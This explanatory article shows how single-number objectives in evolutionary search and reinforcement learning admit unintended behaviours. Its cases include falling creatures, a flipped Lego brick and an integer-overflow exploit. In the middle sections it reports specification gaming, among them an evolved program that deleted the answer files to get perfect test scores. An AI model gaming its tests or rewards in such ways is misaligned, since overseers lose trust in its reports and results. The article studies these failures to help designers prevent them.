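# Single-number objectives: how different behaviours reach the same score, and how search finds unintended ones

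## What a single-number objective asks of a search

In an automated search, a computer generates many candidate solutions to a problem, tests each one, and uses the results to generate better ones. Whoever sets up the search has to define "better", usually by writing a rule that assigns every candidate a single number. This number is the objective. Researchers call it fitness in artificial evolution and reward in reinforcement learning, and "score" is common in both fields. It might be a robot's speed or the number of tests that a piece of software passes.

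One of the best-known early examples dates from 1994, when the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred animated creatures in a simulated world. Each creature had a body of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a "brain", a small network that turned signals such as joint angles and contact with the ground into forces at the joints. The bodies and brains grew from a genetic description that his program altered at random, not from his own designs, and he influenced them mostly through his choice of score. For creatures on land he chose speed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, gives the measure as average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, excluding vertical motion. Sims called the target behaviour "walking", by which he meant any way of moving on land.

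### How a search raises the number

Sims used an evolutionary algorithm that began with a population of about 300 random genetic descriptions. The program grew a creature from each one, placed it in the simulated world, let it move for about ten seconds and recorded its speed. The fastest fifth, or 60 creatures, survived. Their offspring filled the 240 empty places, and faster parents had more offspring. About 40 per cent of the offspring were altered copies of one parent, and the rest combined the genes of two. Small alterations were more likely than large ones, so a child tended to resemble its parents. The program then tested the new population and repeated the cycle.

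Sims ran each search for 50 to 100 generations, or roughly 12,000 to 24,000 different creatures. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor parallel computer. For comparison, in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) used 500 generations of 400 trials each, or 200,000 trials per run, on tasks that included simulated walkers.

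Sims's program checked a few things besides speed. For instance, it removed creatures that had too many blocks or whose blocks stuck inside one another. After those checks, the score alone determined which genetic descriptions survived and how many offspring they had, so two creatures with the same speed had the same prospects, however differently they moved.

Reinforcement learning raises its number by another route. Instead of a population there is typically one learner, the agent. As *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains, at every time step the agent observes the state of its environment, selects an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return G adds up the rewards of a whole run and usually counts later ones for less:

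G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

*Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems* (2026) describes a large family of methods that increase the expected return directly. The policy has adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network. The training program estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected return, shifts all the parameters in the direction that raises it, and repeats.

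Sims's target can easily be written in this form. Suppose an agent moves along a line, and its reward at each step is the change in its position, xₜ₊₁ − xₜ. If γ is 1, the intermediate positions cancel in the sum, and the return is the last position minus the first. Rewards at every step can make learning easier, but two runs with the same start and finish still have the same return.

The "reward hypothesis", quoted in the field overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Whether this is true depends on what one means by goals, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify the exact requirements under which it holds. Even if it holds for a given goal, that would establish only that a suitable reward exists, and the designer would still have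 to find it.

### From candidate to behaviour to score

Two functions describe what happens between a candidate and its score. Let x be the candidate: a genetic description in Sims's case, the weights of a network in reinforcement learning, or the text of a program. Running it produces a behaviour b, and a measuring rule turns the behaviour into a score s:

b = B(x)  and  s = S(b).

Behaviour here means everything the candidate does when it runs, down to the position of every block at every moment. B therefore stands for the simulator and the test conditions, and S for the measuring rule. If the run involves chance, the same candidate can behave differently from one run to the next. *Agent Spaces* (2021) observes that many measures of behaviour used in practice depend on a sampled run of the agent, not on the agent itself. A designer may then have to average the score over several runs.

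The full record of a run is too long to compare easily, so researchers often reduce it to a behaviour descriptor, a short list of measured features. Bendib and colleagues give the foot contact pattern of a walking robot as an example, and a creature's final position would be another. Some papers use the letter b for the descriptor alone. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), for example, writes the result of testing a candidate as a score f(x) and a descriptor b(x). The whole behaviour determines the score, but the descriptor may not, because it can leave out features that affect the score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* that candidates with identical descriptors can differ substantially in performance. For example, two robots may put their feet down in the same order while one takes much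 longer strides.

Information disappears at both steps. Many candidates produce the same behaviour, as Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, note of search spaces in general. A creature's brain may contain parts that have no effect on its movement, and altering them changes x without changing b. The measuring rule then assigns many behaviours the same number. For motion along a straight line, average speed over a test of length T is

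s = (x(T) − x(0)) / T,

where x(t) is now the creature's position at time t. Only the two end points appear in the formula. A creature that finishes five metres from its start after ten seconds scores 0.5 metres per second. It may have crawled at a steady pace or hopped. It may also have stood still for nine seconds and covered the whole distance in one lunge.

The set of behaviours that share the score s is

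{b : S(b) = s}.

Two behaviours rarely get exactly the same score when the score is a continuous quantity such as speed, so it is often more useful to allow a small tolerance, or to include every behaviour that scores at least s. The threshold version is closer to Sims's program, where any creature fast enough to be in the top fifth survived. From the score alone, a designer can tell only that the behaviour belongs to this set.

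An objective is coarse if it records one outcome of a behaviour and nothing about how the outcome was reached. Horizontal speed is a coarse objective, and Sims's creatures achieved it in many ways. Within one run the population often became nearly uniform, but separate runs could end with entirely different ways of moving. Some creatures shuffled or hobbled, some walked like lizards on the corners of their blocks, some wagged a limb in the air to rock themselves forward, and others hopped or moved like inchworms. Sims presented these as successful creatures but did not claim that their speeds were equal, so they are evidence that different behaviours can score well, not that they can score exactly the same.

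This looseness can be useful. Sims acknowledged that the user gives up some control, but he thought that automation could make up for the loss and that some of the resulting movements would have been difficult to invent by hand. A score that also prescribed the gait would have ruled out many of them.

### Acceptable variety, unintended behaviour and exploits

Sometimes every behaviour that a search finds at a given score is acceptable, and the objective needs no repair. A crawler and a hopper both travel over land, which was all that Sims required, and a user can choose between them on looks or energy use. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) treats this variety as an advantage because users can choose afterwards among solutions of similar quality but different behaviour, and need not write every preference into the objective beforehand.

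An unintended behaviour, by contrast, scores well without doing what the designer wanted. It may still obey every rule of the simulated world, as falling over to gain speed did in Sims's early runs. Lehman and colleagues report an example from optics, in which an evolutionary search produced a lens system that performed twice as well as designs other researchers had identified as probably optimal. It met the formal specification, which set no maximum thickness, but any optician would have rejected it because one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

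An exploit is an unintended behaviour that gains its score from a fault in the simulator, the test or the measuring code. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop control software for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, these solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, which earned a top score because the program rewarded low stress on the aircraft.

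A designer can tell a rule-abiding unintended behaviour from an exploit by correcting the suspected fault and running the same candidate again. Without the overflow, Feldt's controllers lose their perfect scores. The thick lens relies on no such fault, so it will keep scoring well until somebody changes the objective. The designer has to repair B if the simulator computes the wrong events, or the code for S if that code computes the wrong number from the right events. If both work as written and the result is still unwelcome, the designer has chosen the wrong S.

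Lehman and colleagues sort their cases into four categories. Two of them, "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", correspond roughly to this distinction. The other two cover results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and results that resemble solutions found in nature. The first two categories are not sharply separated. For example, Lehman and colleagues list an evolved program under misspecified functions that deleted the files containing the correct answers and then received perfect scores from the test code. This looks more like an exploit, since the score came from a fault in the test. The classification largely depends on what the designer took the rules to be.

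### When a higher score stops helping

A search may also fail to reach the best scores. A local optimum is a candidate that scores higher than every variant reachable by an ordinary mutation or a small change of weights, but lower than some more distant candidate. An objective is deceptive if raising the score leads the search away from the best solutions. Lehman and Stanley apply the term broadly, to any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. David Goldberg's older definition, from 1987, concerned how small groups of genes combine.

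Some methods widen the search by changing which candidates it keeps. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores their scores. Quality diversity keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour, usually by dividing the possible descriptors into a grid and storing one candidate per cell. Open-ended search is a broader term for any search meant to keep producing new kinds of solution without a fixed end point.

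Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a score after further gains have stopped improving what the designer wanted. The term comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's paper on language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised models against a learned score and tracked a second, "gold" score that stood in for human judgement. The gold score rose at first, then fell.

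Many authors link this effect to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people adopt it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the general form to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997).

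As a universal rule the adage is too strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that a correlation between a measure and a goal does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other, but adds that not every measure becomes harmful under optimisation. A simple model in the paper by Gao and colleagues illustrates why. Let the score be the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among candidates with score s, the average true quality is then

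s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. The gap between score and quality keeps growing, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall, and concluded that something besides this kind of error contributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines errors that are more often extreme. As such errors become more common relative to the spread of true quality, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

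## Writing a height or speed target and listing what satisfies it

A designer can find some unintended behaviours on paper, before running a search, by writing the measure as a complete formula and listing the behaviours that would score well on it, including unwelcome ones. The formula must specify which point of the body to follow and which moments to count, because a program cannot compute "speed" or "height" without those choices. Sims's speed target and some height targets for jumping creatures are simple enough to work through by hand. The answers look obvious now, although Lehman and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate in hindsight how predictable such results were.

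### A speed target and the creatures that fell over

Sims hoped his land creatures would push themselves along with limbs or move like snakes. Lehman and colleagues report that his first runs instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Falling turned the potential energy of an upright body into horizontal speed. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further.

It is easy to estimate how much a fall was worth. Suppose a thin, uniform column of height H topples without its base slipping. Its centre of mass starts directly above the base and ends a distance of H/2 to one side. Over a test of length T, the column's average horizontal speed is

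s = (H/2) / T = H / (2T).

In a ten-second test, a 10-metre column moves its centre of mass 5 metres and so averages 0.5 metres per second. A 1-metre column averages 0.05. Every extra metre of height adds another 0.05 metres per second, and the column needs neither joints nor a brain to earn it. (The heights are illustrations, not measurements of Sims's creatures.)

A ten-second test is also long enough for the column to finish falling. Under normal gravity, a 10-metre column that starts one degree off vertical hits the ground after a little over four seconds. The fall time grows with the square root of the height, so only a column taller than about 50 metres would still be falling when the test ended.

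A walker half a metre long would have to cover its own length every second to match the 10-metre column. It would also need joints that push in the right order, whereas a creature that falls only needs bigger blocks. Sims's genetic descriptions specified block sizes as numbers, so an ordinary mutation could make a falling creature slightly taller and raise its score slightly. This fits the conclusion of Lehman and colleagues that tall creatures that fell were easier to evolve than creatures that moved actively.

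Sims's remedy was to let each body settle before he scored it. He ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum height, then began measuring speed. Without friction, the ground can't push a toppling column sideways, so its base slides away and its centre of mass drops straight down. A creature that collapsed while settling therefore began the test with no sideways speed and little height left to convert into speed.

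In theory, this remedy can still fail. A tall block with a broad, flat base can stand on end indefinitely, because its centre of mass would have to rise a little before it could fall. A creature with this shape would still be upright after settling, and could then use its joints to push itself over and gain the same H/2.

Speed can also be measured in more than one way. A creature that swims in a circle with a radius of 1 metre, at half a metre per second, covers 5 metres in ten seconds but is never more than 2 metres from its starting point. Its score is 0.5 metres per second if the program divides the path length by the time, and at most 0.2 if it uses the greatest distance from the start instead. Sims used the greatest distance for his swimmers because he wanted them to swim straight. He also gave more weight to their speed in the last part of the test, so that a single push at the beginning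 would earn less than continued swimming.

### Height targets for jumping creatures

Peter Krčah built on Sims's work, using a different simulator. In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008), he proposed an algorithm that evolves a robot's body and neural controller together, starting with minimal structures and adding to them. Lehman and colleagues describe his attempts to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible.

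Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. The search produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. It occasionally produced a tall tower, which scored highly by standing still.

The formula explains the towers. If the centre of gravity is halfway up a body of height h, and the body rises by a distance j, the score is

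h/2 + j.

Two centimetres of extra height add as much to the score as one centimetre of jump. Even the real jumper, which is 15 cm tall, scores slightly more for its height (7.5 cm) than for its jump (7 cm), for a total of 14.5 cm. A motionless tower 1 metre tall scores 50 cm. To match it, a 15 cm creature would have to jump 42.5 cm, about six times as high as Krčah's creatures did.

The list of behaviours that satisfy a measure contains those a search could find and keep, but a particular run may never find any given one. The towers, for example, appeared only occasionally.

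Krčah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored zero. In the new runs, some extremely tall creatures scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumpers, but when Krčah watched them move, he saw that they were not jumping.

These creatures had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long, thin, vertical pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, and as they fell head first, the foot swung up into the air. The block that had started lowest was in the foot, so the score was roughly the length of the pole.

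The heavy head made this easy. When a uniform pole turns upside down, its centre of gravity ends at the height where it started, so the joints have to replace any energy lost on the way. If most of the mass is at the top, the centre of gravity drops by nearly the length of the pole, which releases plenty of energy to swing a light foot upwards. Sims's remedy, a settling period without muscle forces, might not prevent this, because a pole that can stand until it kicks itself over could stay upright during that period and fall afterwards.

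Sims had bred jumpers as well, and one of his scores was the greatest height above the ground of the creature's lowest part. The most natural reading is that the program finds whichever part is lowest at each instant, records its height, and keeps the largest value from the whole test. To compare this with Krčah's measures, let c(t) be the height of the centre of gravity at time t, and zᵢ(t) the height of part i. Let k be the part that was lowest at the start. The scores are then:

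- centre height: the maximum over t of c(t)
- starting-block height: the maximum over t of zₖ(t)
- clearance: the maximum over t of the smallest zᵢ(t)

The table applies them to the two creatures and the tower.

| Behaviour | Centre height (Krčah's first measure) | Starting-block height (Krčah's second measure) | Clearance (Sims's measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15 cm creature jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
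| A 1 m tower stands still | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| A 70 cm pole turns upside down | 35 cm | 70 cm | about 0 cm |

A different behaviour scores highest in each column. The tower has the highest centre, the pole lifts its starting block furthest, and only the jumper has any real clearance.

The figures assume that every body has its centre of gravity at half its height, that the jumper keeps the same posture in the air, and that the lowest part begins at ground level. The 70 cm pole is an illustration, chosen because it scores ten times as much as a 7 cm jump. Krčah's pole creatures were top-heavy, so their centres of gravity would have been higher than half their length. A 70 cm pole with nearly all its mass in the head would have its centre of gravity almost 70 cm up and would beat the tower in the first column too. The last entry assumes that some part of the pole stays on or near the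 ground throughout. If the kick briefly lifted the whole creature off the ground, its clearance would be the height of the gap beneath it.

Clearance cannot exceed starting-block height, because at any instant the lowest block is no higher than block k. The difference between the two scores therefore comes from turning or rearranging the body. For the pole, that difference is the entire 70 cm.

A programmer could also read Sims's "the lowest part" as the part that is lowest when the test begins, and follow that part throughout. This is Krčah's second measure, and the pole would again score 70 cm. The English wording can leave the choice unclear, but to write a formula the programmer has to decide whether to choose the part once, at the start, or again at every instant.

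Sims suggested that jumping could instead be scored by the average height of the creature's lowest part over the whole test, rather than the maximum. A 7 cm jump lasts about a quarter of a second, so a creature that jumps once in ten seconds averages only about 0.1 cm. One that hops without pause, reaching 7 cm every time, averages nearly 4.7 cm, though both creatures have the same maximum. The average is therefore the better score for a designer who wants steady hopping, while the maximum suits one who wants a single high leap.

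Clearance separates the behaviours in the table better than the other two measures, but other behaviours can still satisfy it without much of a jump. For example, a creature might have a heavy body on light legs 1 metre long. If it pulls its legs up within a fifth of a second, its body falls only about 20 cm, and its lowest point is then up to 80 cm above the ground. Its clearance would be more than ten times that of the 15 cm jumper, although its centre of gravity hardly rose. A simulator fault that threw a creature into the air would also produce clearance. Whether the leg-pulling creature is acceptable depends on what the designer means by jumping. It does leave the ground, and human high jumpers also tuck in their legs to clear the bar.

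### A reward for lifting a brick

The result also depended on the choice of reference point in a well-known case from reinforcement learning. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds.

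The obvious reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. This did not work when every attempt began with both bricks on the table, because random movements almost never produced a stack and the arm had nothing to learn from. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. Their published scheme gave the arm 0.125 for bringing its fingertips close to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. Some versions also had rewards that increased smoothly as the arm approached the brick, or as the brick approached its target position.

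The researchers used height to test whether the arm had grasped the brick. The arm earned the grasping reward when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they said "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In effect, they had listed the behaviours that would satisfy the measure and found only one. During development, the arm also earned the reward by flipping the brick over, because the program calculated the reward with what the paper calls "the wrong reference point on the brick".

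Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report in *Specification gaming* that the height was measured at the brick's bottom face, so the arm could raise it by flipping the brick over instead of picking it up. They use "specification gaming" to mean unintended behaviour, including exploits.

Their description suggests that the reward grew with the height of the face. One reader wondered why the arm did not place the brick upside down on top of the other, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna explained in the comments on *Specification gaming* that the reward was a fixed amount once the face was above 3 cm. Stacking the brick upside down would have earned the same grasping reward as flipping it, and was much harder.

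The published values also imply that the arm could have scored higher by stacking the bricks than by flipping one. It received its reward at every step, so flipping a brick at the very start and then leaving it alone would earn at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 in grasping rewards. Stacking the bricks by step 50 would earn about 100 from the remaining steps. If the faulty version used similar amounts, flipping was an easy behaviour that the arm could settle on even though stacking would have scored much higher.

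Popov and colleagues report two more failures from the same stage of the work. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to grip the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. The 3 cm test measured only the brick's height. In the other, the arm kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Listing the behaviours that satisfy each reward separately would probably not have revealed this second failure. The designer would have to work out what reward the arm received at every step between holding the brick and completing the stack.

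Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of the stacked position would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the top of the other brick. They note that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

The failures came from the design of the reward. The final system's policy for the full task stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials with random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the grasping reward. They began attempts at various points along the successful runs of a controller they had already trained, so the learning arm often started close to a completed stack. A reward for stacking alone was then enough, and all the arms they trained learned the task within a million steps. However, this method requires a controller, or a human demonstrator, that can already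 do the task.

The experiment is now dated as robotics work. DeepMind (2021) described an agent that learned to stack several sets of irregular objects. One set often required the robot to use the top object as a tool to flip the bottom one over before stacking. A penalty on flipping, which might have seemed a sensible correction in 2017, would have made this later task harder.

### A checklist before the first run

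A strong search may find behaviours missing from a list that was adequate for a weaker one. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may exploit a slight mistake in the specification through intricate behaviour that a poorer algorithm would never find. The following questions cover the mistakes described in this section and a few similar ones.

- **Body size.** Can a creature score more by growing? If so, how much movement is each extra centimetre worth? Sims limited the number of blocks, but this does not set a low limit on height if the blocks themselves can be long.
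- **Starting energy.** What would a creature score if its joints never moved? Height, compressed joints and initial speed can all pay for movement that the designer meant the creature to produce itself. It is also worth working out the score of a creature that makes one small push and then goes limp.
- **Time window.** Does the score use an average, a maximum or the final value, and when does measurement begin? Over 100 seconds instead of ten, the falling 10-metre column averages only 0.05 metres per second, while a steady walker's average stays the same. If the score were the highest horizontal speed at any moment, the column would earn about 3.3 metres per second, whatever the length of the test.
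- **Reference point.** Which part of the body does the program follow, and from what level does it measure? Subtracting the initial height of the centre of gravity would reduce the tower's score to zero, but a creature that started in a crouch could then score by standing up.
- **Contact.** Which surfaces count, and does touching one's own body count? Sims's contact sensors made no distinction between the ground and another part of the creature, so a designer could not use them alone to tell whether it was airborne. In a 2015 experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, Antoine Cully's team searched for fast gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought that a gait with no foot contact at all was impossible. The search found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The first few tenths of a second did not count,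 so the robot had time to turn over.

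## Finding out how many behaviours share a score

A designer has to run the search and look at more than one result to learn which behaviours it will find and how often, because a list made on paper can't show this. One method is to repeat the search from independent random starts. Another is to estimate the best possible score, then look for different candidates that score nearly as well. Both methods need a rule for deciding when two behaviours are different, and the count can depend on that rule.

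### Repeating the search

Each of Sims's runs tended to settle on one way of moving, which could differ completely from that of another run, so he ran many separate evolutions and inspected the most successful creatures from each. His swimmers included simple paddlers and tail-waggers, creatures with many similar flippers, and long snakes that wound through the water. Jumping seemed to produce fewer strategies than swimming or walking, which suggests some targets allow more variety than others.

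*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) describes a similar result from 2003. Baldassarre and colleagues evolved controllers for a group of robots that had to gather and move towards a light. They obtained three classes of behaviour, but each run ended with only one.

It is easy to calculate how many runs a designer needs. Suppose a second behaviour turns up in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all miss it is

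(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p of seeing a behaviour in any one run is 10 per cent, ten independent runs will all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the designer needs enough runs, n, that 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4, so the designer needs 29 runs.

| Share of runs that end in the second behaviour | Chance that ten runs all miss it | Runs needed to see it with 95% probability |
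|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 25% | 6% | 11 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

By the same calculation, if n runs all end in the same behaviour, other behaviours could still account for up to about 3/n of all runs, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 30 runs, that is about 10 per cent.

Twenty-nine runs of three hours each would have taken more than three and a half days on Sims's computer. At the 200,000 trials per run that Bendib and colleagues used in 2026, the same number of runs would take 5.8 million trials. That many trials may be feasible in a fast simulator, but would rarely be practical on a physical robot.

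The sum also assumes that the starts are independent. Sims occasionally began a second evolution with creatures from an earlier one. A designer should not count two such runs as separate evidence, because the second may inherit its way of moving from the first.

Runs that fail don't help much either. In one task that Gomes and colleagues studied, five robots had to share a single charging station, and the score depended mostly on how many were still alive at the end. Ordinary score-driven evolution came close to the maximum in 10 of 30 runs. In another 10, it never produced a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. A designer counting the behaviours that reach a top score would therefore have had only ten useful runs. With ten, the chance of missing a behaviour that appears in a tenth of successful runs is back to 35 per cent.

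Even many runs of one search method show only the behaviours that method tends to find. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk. Their method adds random noise to the weights of a neural network, tests each altered network for a whole attempt, and shifts the weights towards those that scored higher. It produced a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards. They never observed these gaits with Trust Region Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that explores by varying individual actions.

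The fraction p therefore depends on the search method as well as the objective. If a method never finds backward walking, p is zero for that method, and repeating the search will not reveal the behaviour. Salimans and colleagues mention the gaits briefly, without counting them or comparing their scores, so their observation is weak evidence about how many gaits share a score. It is still a good reason to try a second search method before concluding that only one behaviour exists.

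### Searching close to the best score

Repeated runs leave the discovery of variety to chance. A designer can instead specify how much score to give up, and reward the search for finding different behaviours within that limit. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let R* be the highest return that any policy can achieve. The ε-optimal set contains every policy whose return is within ε of the best:

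{π : R(π) ≥ R* − ε}.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, used this set to train simulated robots that could cope with changed conditions. They could not know R* exactly, so they first trained an agent with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used the agent's return as an estimate. For their walking, hopping and running robots, they set ε to a tenth of this return. If the first agent had settled on a poor behaviour, the estimate would have been too low and the set would have included other poor behaviours.

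They then trained a single network to produce five policies. Besides the state of the robot, the network received a label z, which the program picked at random before each attempt and kept fixed until the end. A second network, the discriminator, learned to guess the label from the states that the robot passed through. The robot earned a bonus when the guess was easy:

bonus = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

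q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label in state s, and p(z) is the probability of picking that label by chance, 1/5 for five labels. If the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct label, the bonus is log 5, or about 1.6. If all five policies pass through the same states, the discriminator can do no better than chance and the bonus is zero.

The program added this bonus, multiplied by ten, to the ordinary reward, but only for attempts whose return was within ε of the estimated best. Without this condition, a search can collect behaviours that are different but useless. Kumar and colleagues also tested DIAYN, an earlier method that rewards recognisable policies and ignores the task. It solved the tasks only occasionally.

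In their simplest experiment, a point had to cross a square arena from one corner to the opposite one. With ordinary soft actor-critic, nearly all the paths were straight lines. The new method produced six policies that took distinct routes to the same goal.

In a harder test with robots, Kumar and colleagues trained a two-legged walker without disturbances, then applied a force to one of its joints for a few time steps early in each attempt. The table gives the returns of its five policies, rounded to whole numbers.

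| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 894 | 855 | 794 | 854 | 856 |
| 30 | 884 | 810 | 384 | 243 | 838 |
| 50 | 788 | 19 | 381 | 656 | 185 |
| 70 | 475 | 514 | 28 | 55 | 6 |
| 90 | 35 | 39 | 30 | 122 | 3 |

Policies 2, 4 and 5 scored within three points of one another in training. At a force of 50, they scored 19, 656 and 185. Having the highest training score didn't guarantee a high score under force either. In a similar test with a hopping robot, the policy with the highest training score fell from 664 to 191 under the strongest force, while another went from 631 to 635.

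The policies could respond differently to a push because the training return came entirely from attempts without one. Two policies can earn the same return while holding their joints at different angles at a given moment, and a push at that moment may topple one and barely slow the other. Policy 2 did far better at a force of 70 than at 50, so its result probably depended on timing rather than general sturdiness. These figures come from a single training run, so they show that policies with nearly equal scores can respond very differently to a push, but not how often this happens.

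Kumar and colleagues used this variety to cope with changed conditions. After each change, they tried each of the five policies once and kept the best. Across three robots and three kinds of disturbance, this worked at least as well as ordinary soft actor-critic with either one policy or five. However, when some of the walker's motors failed, adding the diversity bonus all the time, without the ε condition, worked better.

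The method helps most when the best policy for the new conditions also scores well under the old ones. For example, a new obstacle may block the shortest path but leave a slightly longer one open. After a large change, the best policy may be one that would have scored poorly in training, so the search would have excluded it. This fits the last row of the table, where all five policies failed.

Designers should be cautious when using this method to count behaviours. Five labels can reveal at most five policies, however many exist. Any consistent difference that the discriminator can detect earns the bonus, so two labels may correspond to the same gait with a slightly different posture. The ε-optimal set can also contain unintended behaviours. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policies are less predictable when the reward doesn't match the task.

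### Choosing a behaviour descriptor

To count behaviours consistently, a designer needs a behaviour descriptor and a measure of the distance between two descriptors. *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (Jackson and Daley, 2019) gives the example of an agent's final position, with straight-line distance as the measure. This descriptor distinguishes agents that end up in different places, but not agents that reach the same place by different routes.

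For Atari video games, Jackson and Daley compared the sequences of actions instead. They illustrate the choice of distance measure with two sequences, x12345 and 12345x, in which each character stands for an action. Comparing how often each action occurs gives a difference of zero, because both sequences contain the same six actions. Comparing them position by position gives the largest possible difference, six. Jackson and Daley preferred the edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here the edit distance is two, because the first sequence becomes the second when the x is deleted from the start and another is inserted at the end.

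Counting distinct action sequences can also exaggerate variety. If a character is standing against a wall, pressing the button to move towards the wall has the same visible effect as pressing nothing. The sequences differ, but a person watching the game would see one behaviour.

Gomes and colleagues compared descriptors on a task in which seven robots had to gather into one group. One descriptor recorded the robots' average distance from their common centre every five seconds. Another recorded the number of clusters, where robots less than 25 cm apart belonged to the same cluster. Two behaviours can match on either descriptor and differ on the other.

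Suppose six robots stand evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1 metre, then form two tight groups of three on opposite sides of it. Their average distance from the centre is about 1 metre in both arrangements, so the first descriptor doesn't distinguish them, but the number of clusters changes from six to two. If the two groups then move towards each other until they are half a metre apart, the number of clusters stays at two, but the average distance falls to about 25 cm.

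The choice of descriptor affected which behaviours the researchers found, because their method, novelty search, uses the descriptor to decide what is new. With the distance descriptor, the robots more often used the walls to gather. With the cluster descriptor, they more often followed one another or broke up small groups. Combining the two descriptors gave slightly higher scores than using either alone.

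Adding features can also make a search less effective. For the charging task, Gomes and colleagues first described behaviours by two features, the number of surviving robots and their average energy. When they added average speed and distance from the charging station, the search more often found a behaviour in which robots left the station, waited almost motionless nearby to save energy, and returned when they ran low. However, much of the search then went into new combinations of speed and distance in which at most one robot survived, and the best scores were significantly lower.

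This problem arises when the descriptor guides the search. A designer who only wants to sort the results of finished runs can record many features. The most useful features are usually those that matter to the user but are missing from the score. For a walking robot, these might include energy use, the order in which the feet touch the ground, and the largest force on any joint. Final position would add little if the score already measures distance travelled in a straight line.

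It also helps to watch the results. Gomes and colleagues found some solutions that looked alike but had different descriptors, because the robots returned to the charging station at different energy levels. Whether these count as one behaviour or several depends on why the designer is counting. An animator might reasonably treat them as one, while an engineer choosing a battery might count them separately.

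### When it matters which behaviour the search returns

Having several behaviours with the same score is harmless if the designer cares only about the outcome and will use the result under the test conditions. In the charging task, for example, successful robots shared the station in three ways. Some left and wandered around the arena, some circled the station, and some waited nearby. All three behaviours scored above 0.95, out of a practical maximum of about 0.98. Any of them would suit a designer who only wanted to keep the robots alive in that arena.

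The choice matters more when conditions will change, or when the designer cares about something that the score leaves out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in predictive models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out test data. Such models may behave very differently in use, and the designer can't choose between them by test score.

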